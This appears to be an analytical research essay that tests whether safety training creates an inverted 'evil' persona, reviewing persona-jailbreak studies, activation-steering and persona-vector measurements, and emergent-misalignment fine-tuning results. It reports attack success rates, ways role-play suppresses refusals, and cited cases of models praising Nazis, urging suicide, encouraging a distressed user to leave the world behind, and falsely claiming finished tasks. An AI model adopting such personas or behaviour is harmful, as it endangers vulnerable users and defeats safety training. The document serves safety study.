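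Ordinary characters had a large effect on success rates when Park and colleagues combined them with a separate attack. One attack on a small Llama 2 model succeeded on 2% of requests without a character and on 58% when the model had a conscientious personality. With another attack and model, adding a character reduced success from 54% to as little as 2%. No trait was safe or unsafe in every case. In a further test with roles that users had shared online, the attack alone had a 14% success rate. Adding a philosophy tutor role raised that rate by 50 percentage points, while adding the role of an engineer who speeds up software lowered it by 10.

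A conscientious helper and a philosophy tutor are not opposites of the Assistant. If characters like these can raise an attack's success rate by 50 points or more, a similar rise with a villain doesn't show that the villain's reversed values caused it. Such a rise fits mismatched generalization better, since safety training may work less reliably when the model plays an unfamiliar role.

The effect of a character can also fade. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with assigned characters at first complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones more often than the same models without characters. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and moved back towards the plain models' level. This counts against the persistence claim for assigned characters. Characters also don't seem to flip for no reason. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*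 (2026), Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues pushed assigned personality traits towards their opposites in eight models, with varying success, by adding text that suggested the opposite traits. Unrelated text had almost no effect.

### One villain or many specialists?

In Shah and colleagues' results, the rate of harmful replies varied widely by category. Averaged over the three models, 96% of replies were harmful for xenophobia, 3% for theft and 0% for cannibalism. An inverted persona would have all the Assistant's values reversed, so one might expect it to endorse theft as readily as xenophobia. The table gives a selection of the 43 categories.

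| Category | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| Cult behaviour | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Ableism | 100% | 73% | 33% |
| Body shaming | 27% | 91% | 2% |
| Harassment or bullying | 2% | 76% | 0% |
| Computer malware | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Theft | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Cannibalism | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low rates may reflect weak prompts more than any limit on what the models would write, though the results look as if the models play some specialists well and others badly. Each category had only one question, which may have given the character little chance to say anything harmful. The 45 replies also came from just five characters, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 independent tests. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes proposed characters who did not suit the question. They report that with small changes by a person, the attack could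 produce harmful replies for almost every question.

Differences between models are easier to interpret, because all three received the same questions and characters. On harassment, Claude 2 gave harmful replies 76% of the time, GPT-4 2% and Vicuna never. The wording of the questions cannot explain that gap, but it could come from differences in safety training or in how well each model plays a bully. The placement of the character descriptions may also matter, since Claude 2 did not accept system prompts and received them in the user's message.

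The tailoring also seems to favour the view that the characters are separate specialists rather than expressions of one alter ego. Shah and colleagues write that success depends strongly on the choice of character. However, they never tested characters on questions from other categories, such as asking the propagandist about theft, so they cannot say how badly a mismatched character would do. Researchers could test this by giving the characters from each category the questions from all the others. If the characters all express one alter ego, a mismatched character should do nearly as well as a matching one, whereas if they are separate specialists, harmful replies should be common only when the character fits the question.

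Pour, rusheb and colleagues (2023) summarised the work in a forum post of the same title. A reader, Roger Dearnaley, offered a plainer interpretation there: the attack amounts to asking what an unreasonable person would say about a bad thing, and the model often answers if the attacker tries enough variants. This is the ordinary role-play account. The high average rates suggest that it often took very few variants.

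A defender of the inverted persona can reasonably reply that the bigot, the swindler and the propagandist may all be roles played by the same character, who lacks the Assistant's concern for other people. Tailoring the persona to the question would then only supply a role that makes the answer plausible. A bigot has an obvious answer to a question about foreigners but not to one about shoplifting, even if the underlying character would approve of both bigotry and shoplifting.

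If this reply is right, different hostile characters should have something in common inside the model. Some evidence suggests they do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports one internal feature that was more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also examines the model's internal activity during persona jailbreaks. But a shared feature could simply represent hostility or rule-breaking, which are common in novels and news reports. To support the facilitation claim, researchers would have to show that training the Assistant made the feature easier to activate.

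### Jekyll, Hyde and the good Samaritan

A second study, *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023), avoids some of these problems. It used 40 openly harmful questions, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud, to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models almost never gave dangerous content when asked plainly, so the baseline does measure their resistance.

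The researchers had a model write long biographies of a mercenary, a hacker, a propagandist and a scammer, and then asked each character the ten questions in its field. They also tried giving the model only a name, either a neutral one such as James Smith or one the model had invented for a villain, and used each name for all 40 questions. The table shows how many questions drew dangerous content, including replies with a warning.

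| Character | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Neutral name only (two tried) | 4 and 5 | 13 and 14 |
| Villain's name only (four tried) | 2 to 27 | 27 to 31 |
| Full biography of a specialist | 38 | 40 |

The neutral names provide a control that Shah and colleagues lacked. On Gemini, acting as someone called James Smith accounts for about a third of the full effect, although most of those replies carried a warning. It accounts for a much smaller share on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so most of the effect there came from the character's description.

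A single villain's name could work for physical harm, malware and fraud, which is some evidence for a general alter ego. But for hate speech, a name alone never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and worked on at most two of the ten questions on Gemini. The names also seem to have worked through ordinary associations. GPT-3.5 Turbo had given its propagandist the title of doctor, and her name did no better than the neutral ones. Collu and colleagues suspect that the title made her sound trustworthy. Gemini tended to give its villains eastern European names, as spy fiction often does. This fits the ordinary role-play account, which predicts that a model will build a stock character from a few hints.

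Collu and colleagues could not get past the safeguards by using notorious real people such as Adolf Hitler or Pablo Escobar as personas. If success depended on being as far as possible from the Assistant, Hitler should have been one of the best choices. Safety training had probably covered notorious names and missed invented ones. Collu and colleagues cite the Waluigi effect as a motivation for their attack, but they explain its success by saying that the rules apply to the truthful assistant and not to other characters. That explanation amounts to mismatched generalization and would apply to any character, good or bad.

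Some details call for caution. The researchers counted an attack as a success as soon as the model began to comply, because it usually gave more detail when asked. Some answers stayed general, however. The model also dropped its character when a request became too explicit, which is slight evidence against the persistence claim. When the researchers tried to reproduce Shah and colleagues' approach on ChatGPT 3.5, the model always identified a rule violation. They think the approach made its purpose too obvious.

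Collu and colleagues then gave the models trustworthy characters. This bears on Cleo Nardo's argument, which covers traits described in a prompt as well as those instilled by training. If describing a virtuous character makes its opposite easier to elicit, a good Samaritan in the system prompt should be a poor defence.

The researchers combined four jailbreak prompts with the 40 questions to make 160 attacks. Without any defence, 114 worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 89 on Gemini. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, telling the model to behave like the good Samaritan blocked 63 of the 114. A more direct instruction to act as the character blocked 104, and a team of trustworthy experts blocked 106.

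The results were different for Gemini, where the milder instruction blocked only 10 of the 89 working attacks and let through 20 that had previously failed. This looks more like the Waluigi effect than any other result in the two studies. But the more direct instruction blocked 25 attacks and let through only 4, and the team of experts blocked 33 and let through 3. If the good character had been calling up its opposite, telling the model more firmly to be that character should have made the results worse. Some of the changes in both directions may also be due to chance, and running the 160 attacks again without any defence would show how many.

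The conversations suggest another reason for the failures. Some of the jailbreaks were stories, and the good Samaritan sometimes became another character in the plot instead of guiding the model's conduct. In other cases the defence changed the plot, and the hero persuaded the villain to reform. So a story can turn towards the good character as well as away from it, which is unexpected on Nardo's account of villains as a stable end point. The defence also made a model with a trustworthy character hesitate when asked how to make a fire, until the user explained that it was for camping.

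### Do the same characters work on other requests and models?

A character that worked on any request would be better evidence for a general alter ego than a set of characters that each worked on only some kinds of request. Later researchers have found characters that come close. In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 35 characters that raised attack success rates on all nine sets of harmful requests they reported. On the more vulnerable of two small open models, the rates rose from 0–33% to 32–99%. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a single character that cut GPT-4o mini's refusals on 520 harmful requests from 98.7% to 1.3%. It worked almost as well on GPT-4o but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

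Zhang and colleagues first searched for characters that drew the fewest refusals, and found a playful one, fond of jokes, rather than a villain. With this character, the model mostly stopped refusing and steered the conversation elsewhere, and the share of harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. When they instead kept the characters that drew the most harmful answers, the search produced a charming schemer, who raised the share of harmful answers on another set of requests from 22.5% to 45.1%.

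The schemer is the better candidate for an inverted persona, and it worked on many requests. But this kind of search discards every character that works on only a few requests, so it will tend to end with general ones even if the model has no single alter ego. Li and colleagues' characters were also fairly varied, with only about one pair in ten nearly identical by their measure of similarity in meaning. Researchers could still test the facilitation claim by running such a search on a model before and after safety training.

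Persona attacks can also transfer between models, but this doesn't by itself show that the models share a hidden villainous persona, because attacks without any character can transfer too. GPT-4 wrote Shah and colleagues' characters, but they worked better on Claude 2 than on GPT-4. Collu and colleagues found that Gemini refused to invent a hacker but readily played one that ChatGPT had written. For attacks without a character, Shah and colleagues cite earlier work that used strings of text that often look like gibberish. Attacks developed on Vicuna succeeded 46.9% of the time on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

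Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and found that attacks transfer more reliably between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. This is a more general explanation than a shared villain persona because it covers the transfer of both persona attacks and gibberish. It doesn't rule out a shared villain persona, since similar models may well play similar characters.

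## What measurements inside the models show

Jailbreak success rates don't show whether a model's hostile characters have a common source. In models with public weights, researchers can look for one by recording the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. If the Waluigi effect is real, these measurements should reveal an opposite character that is closely tied to the Assistant and that training has strengthened.

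### How researchers find a direction and test it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers for that token. These numbers are the model's activations. An activation direction is a pattern across them that tracks a concept or trait. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe the standard way to find one. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

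v = (average of h over texts with the trait) − (average of h over texts without it)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token. Researchers usually rescale v to length one. The projection, written ⟨h, v⟩, then measures how far new activations point along v. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

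A direction found this way might really track something else that differs between the two sets, such as the length of the replies. To check, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes:

h ← h + c × v

A direction affects behaviour if larger values of c bring out more of the trait and a random direction of the same size does not. Making c negative reverses the direction, so researchers can always steer a model away from the Assistant. Being able to do this is not by itself evidence that training built an opposite character. The evidence has to come from the kind of character that appears when the model is steered away.

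### What lies furthest from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* contains the most direct search. It covers three chatbots with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, the researchers listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five standing instructions for each role and had the chatbots answer 240 questions in that role, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed the replies that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes still called itself an AI.

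The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first component was almost the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end of this component but near the middle of the others.

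This suggested a simpler definition, which the researchers used from then on:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

Steering, like the list of roles, did not reveal the villain one might expect at the far end if training had created a mirror image of the Assistant. The printed replies are strange but not cruel. The researchers told the models to act as a lawyer, a debugger or one of 48 other roles that resemble the Assistant, and then asked them who they were. Without steering, the models usually described themselves as an AI that could help with that kind of work. When the researchers pushed Qwen slightly away from the Assistant, it invented human lives, including that of an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made the models mystical and theatrical. For example, Gemma, playing a judge, said it was the gavel and the scale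 of justice.

The results for traits are less clear. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main component in Gemma and Qwen ran from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial. In Llama it ran from agreeable to antagonistic, with pettiness and bitterness at the antagonistic end. Narcissists and zealots were also among the roles least like the default Assistant in Gemma and Llama. This is some support for the idea that the Assistant has an unpleasant opposite, at least in Llama, although being petty is very different from wanting to harm people.

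The far end of the axis also depends on which roles the researchers included, because the axis compares the Assistant with the average of those roles. If most of the roles had been murderers, the far end would have been a murderer. The result therefore shows how the Assistant differs from a broad range of characters, and it doesn't rule out a villain elsewhere in the space.

The researchers mapped only one base model, the one from which Google made the Gemma chatbot, and found a nearly identical structure. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chatbot. These figures probably overstate the match, because the base model was reading replies that the chatbot had written. But a separate test gave similar evidence. The researchers took the axis from two chatbots and used it to steer the corresponding base models while they completed first-person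 sentences about the speaker's job or personality. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more friendly and helpful traits, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Later training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model could already write, as the ordinary role-play account predicts. The tests did not compare how easily a hostile character appears before and after that training.

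### Persona jailbreaks and distance from the Assistant

The researchers also tested 1,100 persona and question pairs from the attack by Shah and colleagues. The models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. As in the original study, part of this gap comes from questions that are innocent without the persona.

Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies, mostly without making the models refuse. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist recommended boycotts instead of vandalism. Steering away from the Assistant raised the jailbreak rate only slightly. If the far end of the axis were a hostile character, one would expect a larger increase, although the rates were already high and had limited room to rise.

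A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes the activations only when they leave the Assistant's usual range:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, rescaled to a length of one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the formula changes nothing, and if it is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring it back up to 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. The researchers picked this setting after comparing many on the same kinds of test, so the figure may be slightly too high. The result is still strong evidence that these jailbreaks work partly by moving the model away from the Assistant.

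Models that move further from the Assistant tend to give harmful replies more often, but moving away does not in itself make a model harmful. In another experiment, the researchers gave each model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The distance of the first reply from the Assistant had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the second reply was harmful, so distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared).

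Distance from the Assistant explains only part of the harmful behaviour, and the character being played explains some of the rest. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. If moving away from the Assistant meant becoming its opposite, the angel should have given them about as often. Replies close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so it seems that distance makes harmful behaviour possible and the role determines how likely it is.

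### Whether the character lasts

The largest set of conversations in *The Assistant Axis* involved no jailbreak. Three language models played users who wanted help with code or writing, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each model held 100 conversations on each topic with each chatbot, lasting up to 15 turns. The chatbots stayed close to the Assistant when coding or writing but drifted from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations.

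If the persistence claim is right, a model that has reached the opposite character will stay there whatever the user writes next. To see what determined a chatbot's position on the axis, the researchers turned each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. They report an R² (the share of variation the predictions explain) of between 0.53 and 0.77, so the latest message was a good guide to the model's position.

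This counts against the persistence claim, but less than it might seem to, because messages in the same conversation tend to be alike. If a chatbot drifted during an emotional conversation and got stuck, the later messages would still be emotional and would still predict its position well. The messages poorly predicted the change from one reply to the next, with an R² of 0.10. A better test would be to send the same ordinary message to a chatbot that had drifted and to one that had not, and compare the replies.

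Some case studies show harmful drift, again without a jailbreak. Qwen called a user who was developing delusions about AI a "pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama became the close companion of a distressed user and supported the user's wish to leave the world behind. In both cases the user kept pushing the conversation in the same direction, so we can't tell whether the model would have recovered after a change of subject. Both characters were affectionate and agreed with the user far too readily, rather than being hostile.

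Researchers directly tested recovery after a jailbreak only once. They told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while ordinary requests for explanations and practical advice eventually moved it back into the Assistant's usual range. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the sampled replies, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

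The researchers describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", the reverse of Cleo Nardo's conjecture. But the evidence comes from only one conversation with one model, and half of the replies still complied. The jailbreak was also still in the conversation, so the model might have recovered more fully if the user had explicitly ended the role.

A model that returns to the Assistant's position may not return to the Assistant's behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how chatbots change during long coding sessions. When it steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, the model's position recovered but its style of reply did not. The axis therefore does not capture everything that changes when a model drifts. In the insider-trading case, the refusals are better evidence of recovery than the projection.

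Models can also switch roles quickly and switch back. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers gave the model a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious. As the model took each side in turn, its activations flipped back and forth along this direction, so that the answer that suited the current role was represented as true. This is what one would expect if the model follows whichever role the latest text calls for.

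In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and an internal direction for ethical answers also flipped. This result supports the part of Nardo's argument that survived criticism, that a user can bring out the opposite of a well-defined character with a few words. But the user asked for the reversal, and the researchers did not compare the result with the base model.

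The changes were much narrower without such a request. Lampinen and colleagues also used a conversation in which the model makes spiritual claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, up from 22%, but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. A character that reversed the Assistant's honesty as a whole should have got many of the general questions wrong too.

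### Whether a jailbroken model still registers harm

A model that answers a harmful request may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish these cases by recording activations at the end of the user's request and again after the few formatting tokens before the reply. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model went on to refuse them. After the formatting tokens, activations depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse.

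Zhao and colleagues found two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, whose cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. To check that the two directions do different things, they asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though the same steering made the model refuse harmless requests in other tests.

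A reader of the forum summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering no to a question is different from refusing to answer it. The researcher who replied agreed that the refusal direction may simply promote words typical of refusals. If so, the name "refusal" overstates what the direction does, but this doesn't affect the evidence that models encode harmfulness separately.

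Some kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Chua and colleagues found this pattern for DAN-style persona prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. An attack that rewrote requests in more innocent terms lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and one that hid requests in computer code lowered both. Once the model was writing its answer to a DAN-style prompt, both signals were strong, but by then it had begun to comply. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

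Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the same effect for role-play in more detail. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and compared the two with and without a role-play prompt around them. Their score is

score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where r is the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests in their plain form, and δ is the same difference inside the role-play prompt. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as in the plain form, and 0 means that it has disappeared along that direction. The table gives the scores in later layers for three open models.

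| Where the researchers measured | Role-play removed the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75 to 0.80 | not given here |
| Where the reply begins | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less effect at the start of the reply. Reversing that change inside the model brought refusals back. Similar edits also made models refuse harmless requests, so they did not restore the original behaviour exactly.

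Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points, perhaps partly because compliance was already high. Still, most of the effect did not need an assigned persona, and the settings were respectable, such as academic and historical analysis.

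*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar result. Its researchers found a persona direction that was distinct from refusal and removed it from a model under a role-play attack. The attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time. When they also strengthened refusal, the rate fell to 17.5%. If the persona alone had been suppressing refusal, removing it should have been enough to stop the attack. People who can edit a model's activations can also weaken its refusals directly, without giving it a character.

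An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found instead that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested. The choice of attacks may partly explain the disagreement, because poems and distracting tasks had the largest effect in that study, while the later results concern personas and role-play. The jailbreaks that lowered the signal most were not the most successful ones, so the drop can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

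For role-play, the evidence better supports the view that the model detects the harm but still fails to refuse, as expected if other goals outweigh safety training. This does not rule out an inverted persona, because a villain would also recognise a harmful request, but would differ in preferring it.

### What an evil persona prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict these scores. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction changed which task it chose.

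The researchers then instructed the models to play an evil persona. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, whereas a perfect inversion would have a correlation of −1. The persona reversed some of the Assistant's preferences but left many others roughly unchanged. One likely reason is that the pool included many tasks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where even an evil character has little reason to want the opposite.

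In Gemma, the probe scored harmful replies 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics with the default Assistant, but 1.15 points above them with the evil persona. The difference did not change sign for a control probe trained on a separate model that only encoded the text. So the evil persona seems to take the Assistant's own way of marking a task as good and apply it to harmful tasks.

Gilg and colleagues tested seven personas, and a probe trained on any one of them predicted the preferences of every other better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest. The evil persona shares this machinery with all the rest and has no special link to the Assistant, so the finding above only superficially resembles Nardo's idea that a model can get a waluigi by flipping the signs on a luigi. The researchers also looked for preferences that stayed the same under every persona, which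 one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of any.

### Where the "evil" direction comes from

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for trait directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of the trait. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the researchers take the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of reply these produce. They can use this difference, called a persona vector, to steer a model or monitor how it changes.

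Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version of this method to find out when such directions form. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. A usable "evil" direction appeared within the first 0.22% of the base model's training. The direction changed a good deal afterwards, and the earliest version had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one. Even so, the early version could steer the finished chatbot towards evil replies.

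The direction therefore existed long before anyone trained an Assistant. A defender of the Waluigi effect could still argue that the later training made it more powerful. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come close to testing that, because they steered the model at several stages and included other traits that can serve as controls.

Their first results are mixed. Steering produced more evil in models trained on example conversations than in the base model, as the facilitation claim predicts. However, it also produced more sycophancy and humour but less rudeness, even though rudeness is as opposed to the Assistant's manner as evil is. The researchers think evil increased because trait directions are easier to extract from chatbots. That can't be the full explanation, since evil also increased when they used directions from the base model. The base model and the chatbots received their questions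 in different formats, which may have affected the comparison.

The next stage, which trained the model on preferences between replies, reduced the effect of steering towards both evil and sycophancy. The final stage reduced it slightly further. In a second open model, Apertus 8B, "evil" directions from most of the base model's training had almost no effect on the finished chatbot. The facilitation claim predicts the opposite for the training that most directly discourages harmful replies. The test isn't conclusive, because adding a direction to a model's activations can become less effective while a well-chosen prompt still works.

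The word "evil" also covers several traits here. As the base model trained, the replies used to find the direction became more sadistic, and the evil and impolite directions developed in parallel. Steering along the "evil" direction may therefore produce some rudeness as well as malice.

### What these methods can miss

All of these measurements come from models with public weights, mostly with between 7 billion and 122 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None of the three models in *The Assistant Axis* was among the most capable of its time, and the researchers switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. Size may matter, because Lampinen and colleagues found that activations shifted more during conversations in larger Gemma models than in smaller ones. Only the companies that own closed models can make the same measurements on them.

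The methods also assume that a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that this direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a direction's meaning can change within a single conversation, and Gilg and colleagues found that steering along one direction made an evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. The components that separate the 275 roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply, but some could reflect aspects of character that the roles did not capture.

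Nardo's disguised waluigi would be especially hard to find, because the researchers built their role vectors from replies in which a judge could see the role, and a character that behaves exactly like the Assistant would produce none. Its activations might still differ from the Assistant's, but researchers would need some examples of it dropping the disguise before they could recognise the difference.

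## What experiments that change a model's training show

Researchers can also change a model's training and check which characters become easier to bring out. The facilitation claim is about what training does, so only this kind of experiment can test it directly.

### The missing comparison

A test of the facilitation claim compares how easily the opposite character and a control character appear before and after training. The effect specific to the opposite is

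F = ln(O after / O before) − ln(C after / C before)

where O is the odds that a prompt brings out the opposite character, and C is the odds for a control such as a pirate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both characters appear 20% of the time before training, and that afterwards the opposite appears 30% of the time and the pirate 50%. The opposite has become easier to elicit, but F is 0.54 − 1.39 = −0.85, because training helped the pirate more. The facilitation claim needs F to be above zero.

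No published study seems to have run this test in full on the Assistant and a hostile opposite. Lee and colleagues nevertheless call the Waluigi effect an "empirical phenomenon", citing forum posts and jailbreak studies such as Shah and colleagues'. That study tested only finished chatbots, so it cannot show that training made a hostile persona easier to elicit.

The before-and-after design is practical, though. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) used it to measure how much a persona's country, the United States or India, affects a model's answers. The persona also had a preference, and the researchers compared the country's effect when that preference was relevant to the question and when it was not. Training lowered the country's relative influence in three models, raised it in one, and had no clear effect in two. If the effect of training on hostile characters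 varies as much, a test on one model will not show what training does in general.

### Emergent misalignment and plain compliance

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further, on a small set of examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This behaviour looks much more like an inverted Assistant than DAN did.

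Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Those models showed no broad misalignment in the standard tests, so the code alone does not explain the change in the original models. The original examples probably had a different effect because only a malicious or careless assistant would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, which made them evidence about the assistant's character.

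A model that merely stops refusing behaves differently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that the company trained without examples of refusals and then rewarded for answering every request. On 44 questions chosen to bring out bad behaviour, 7% of its replies counted as misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions.

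This unrequested malice is serious, but it was confined to a few subjects. OpenAI had trained this model to supply cruel insults and instructions for self-harm on request, so the malice was close to what it had learned to provide. The researchers found no general misalignment across the questions. Training can therefore remove a model's refusals without reversing the Assistant's other values.

The same work comes closest to the missing comparison, because OpenAI applied the same harmful training to models with and without safety training. When GPT-4o was trained on written examples of wrong advice, both versions became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. When reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. If safety training had made an opposite character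 easy to bring out, the safety-trained models should have become misaligned more readily.

This evidence against the facilitation claim has limits. The researchers brought out the bad behaviour with further training rather than prompts. Both versions had also learned to be helpful, so the comparison covers only the safety part of the Assistant's character. And, as the researchers suggest, the helpful-only model may have started behaving badly more readily under reinforcement learning because its behaviour was worse to begin with.

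Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, also separate compliance from bad character. They altered two small open models in several ways until the models complied with nearly every harmful request. The versions trained with reinforcement learning still rated the same requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. When these versions were prompted to consider safety first, the average harmfulness of their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5.00 to 1.00 for Qwen and from 5.00 to 2.70 for Llama. These drops would be surprising if the training had given the models a firmly villainous persona.

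Models trained on written harmful answers lost much of this ability to judge requests. Kabir and Tiganj say the safety reminder had a negligible effect on them, which fits the results for Qwen (4.8 to 4.1) but not Llama (4.9 to 2.5). So the contrast between the two kinds of training is clear only in Qwen.

The versions altered by reinforcement learning also claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing, and made up information about things that don't exist. These are the faults of an assistant too eager to please. But their character did not stay exactly the same. Their answers to personality questionnaires shifted, and in Qwen the shift was larger on questionnaires about dark traits such as narcissism than on those about ordinary personality.

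Traits learned in one area tend to spread to others in a regular way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a relationship that holds across model families and has the form

Φ⁻¹(rate in new areas) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained areas) + b

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and a and b describe the line that fits the data. The rates are for the trained trait itself, such as being unsafe or sycophantic. The same design could test the facilitation claim if researchers trained a model to be kind in one area and counted cruel replies in the others.

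### What the "toxic persona" feature responds to

The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out why narrow training has such broad effects. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's base model and obtained 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

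The "toxic persona" feature is the strongest of the ten. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious people in ordinary text and, in chat logs, on jailbreaks and passages users had flagged as offensive. Increasing it made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

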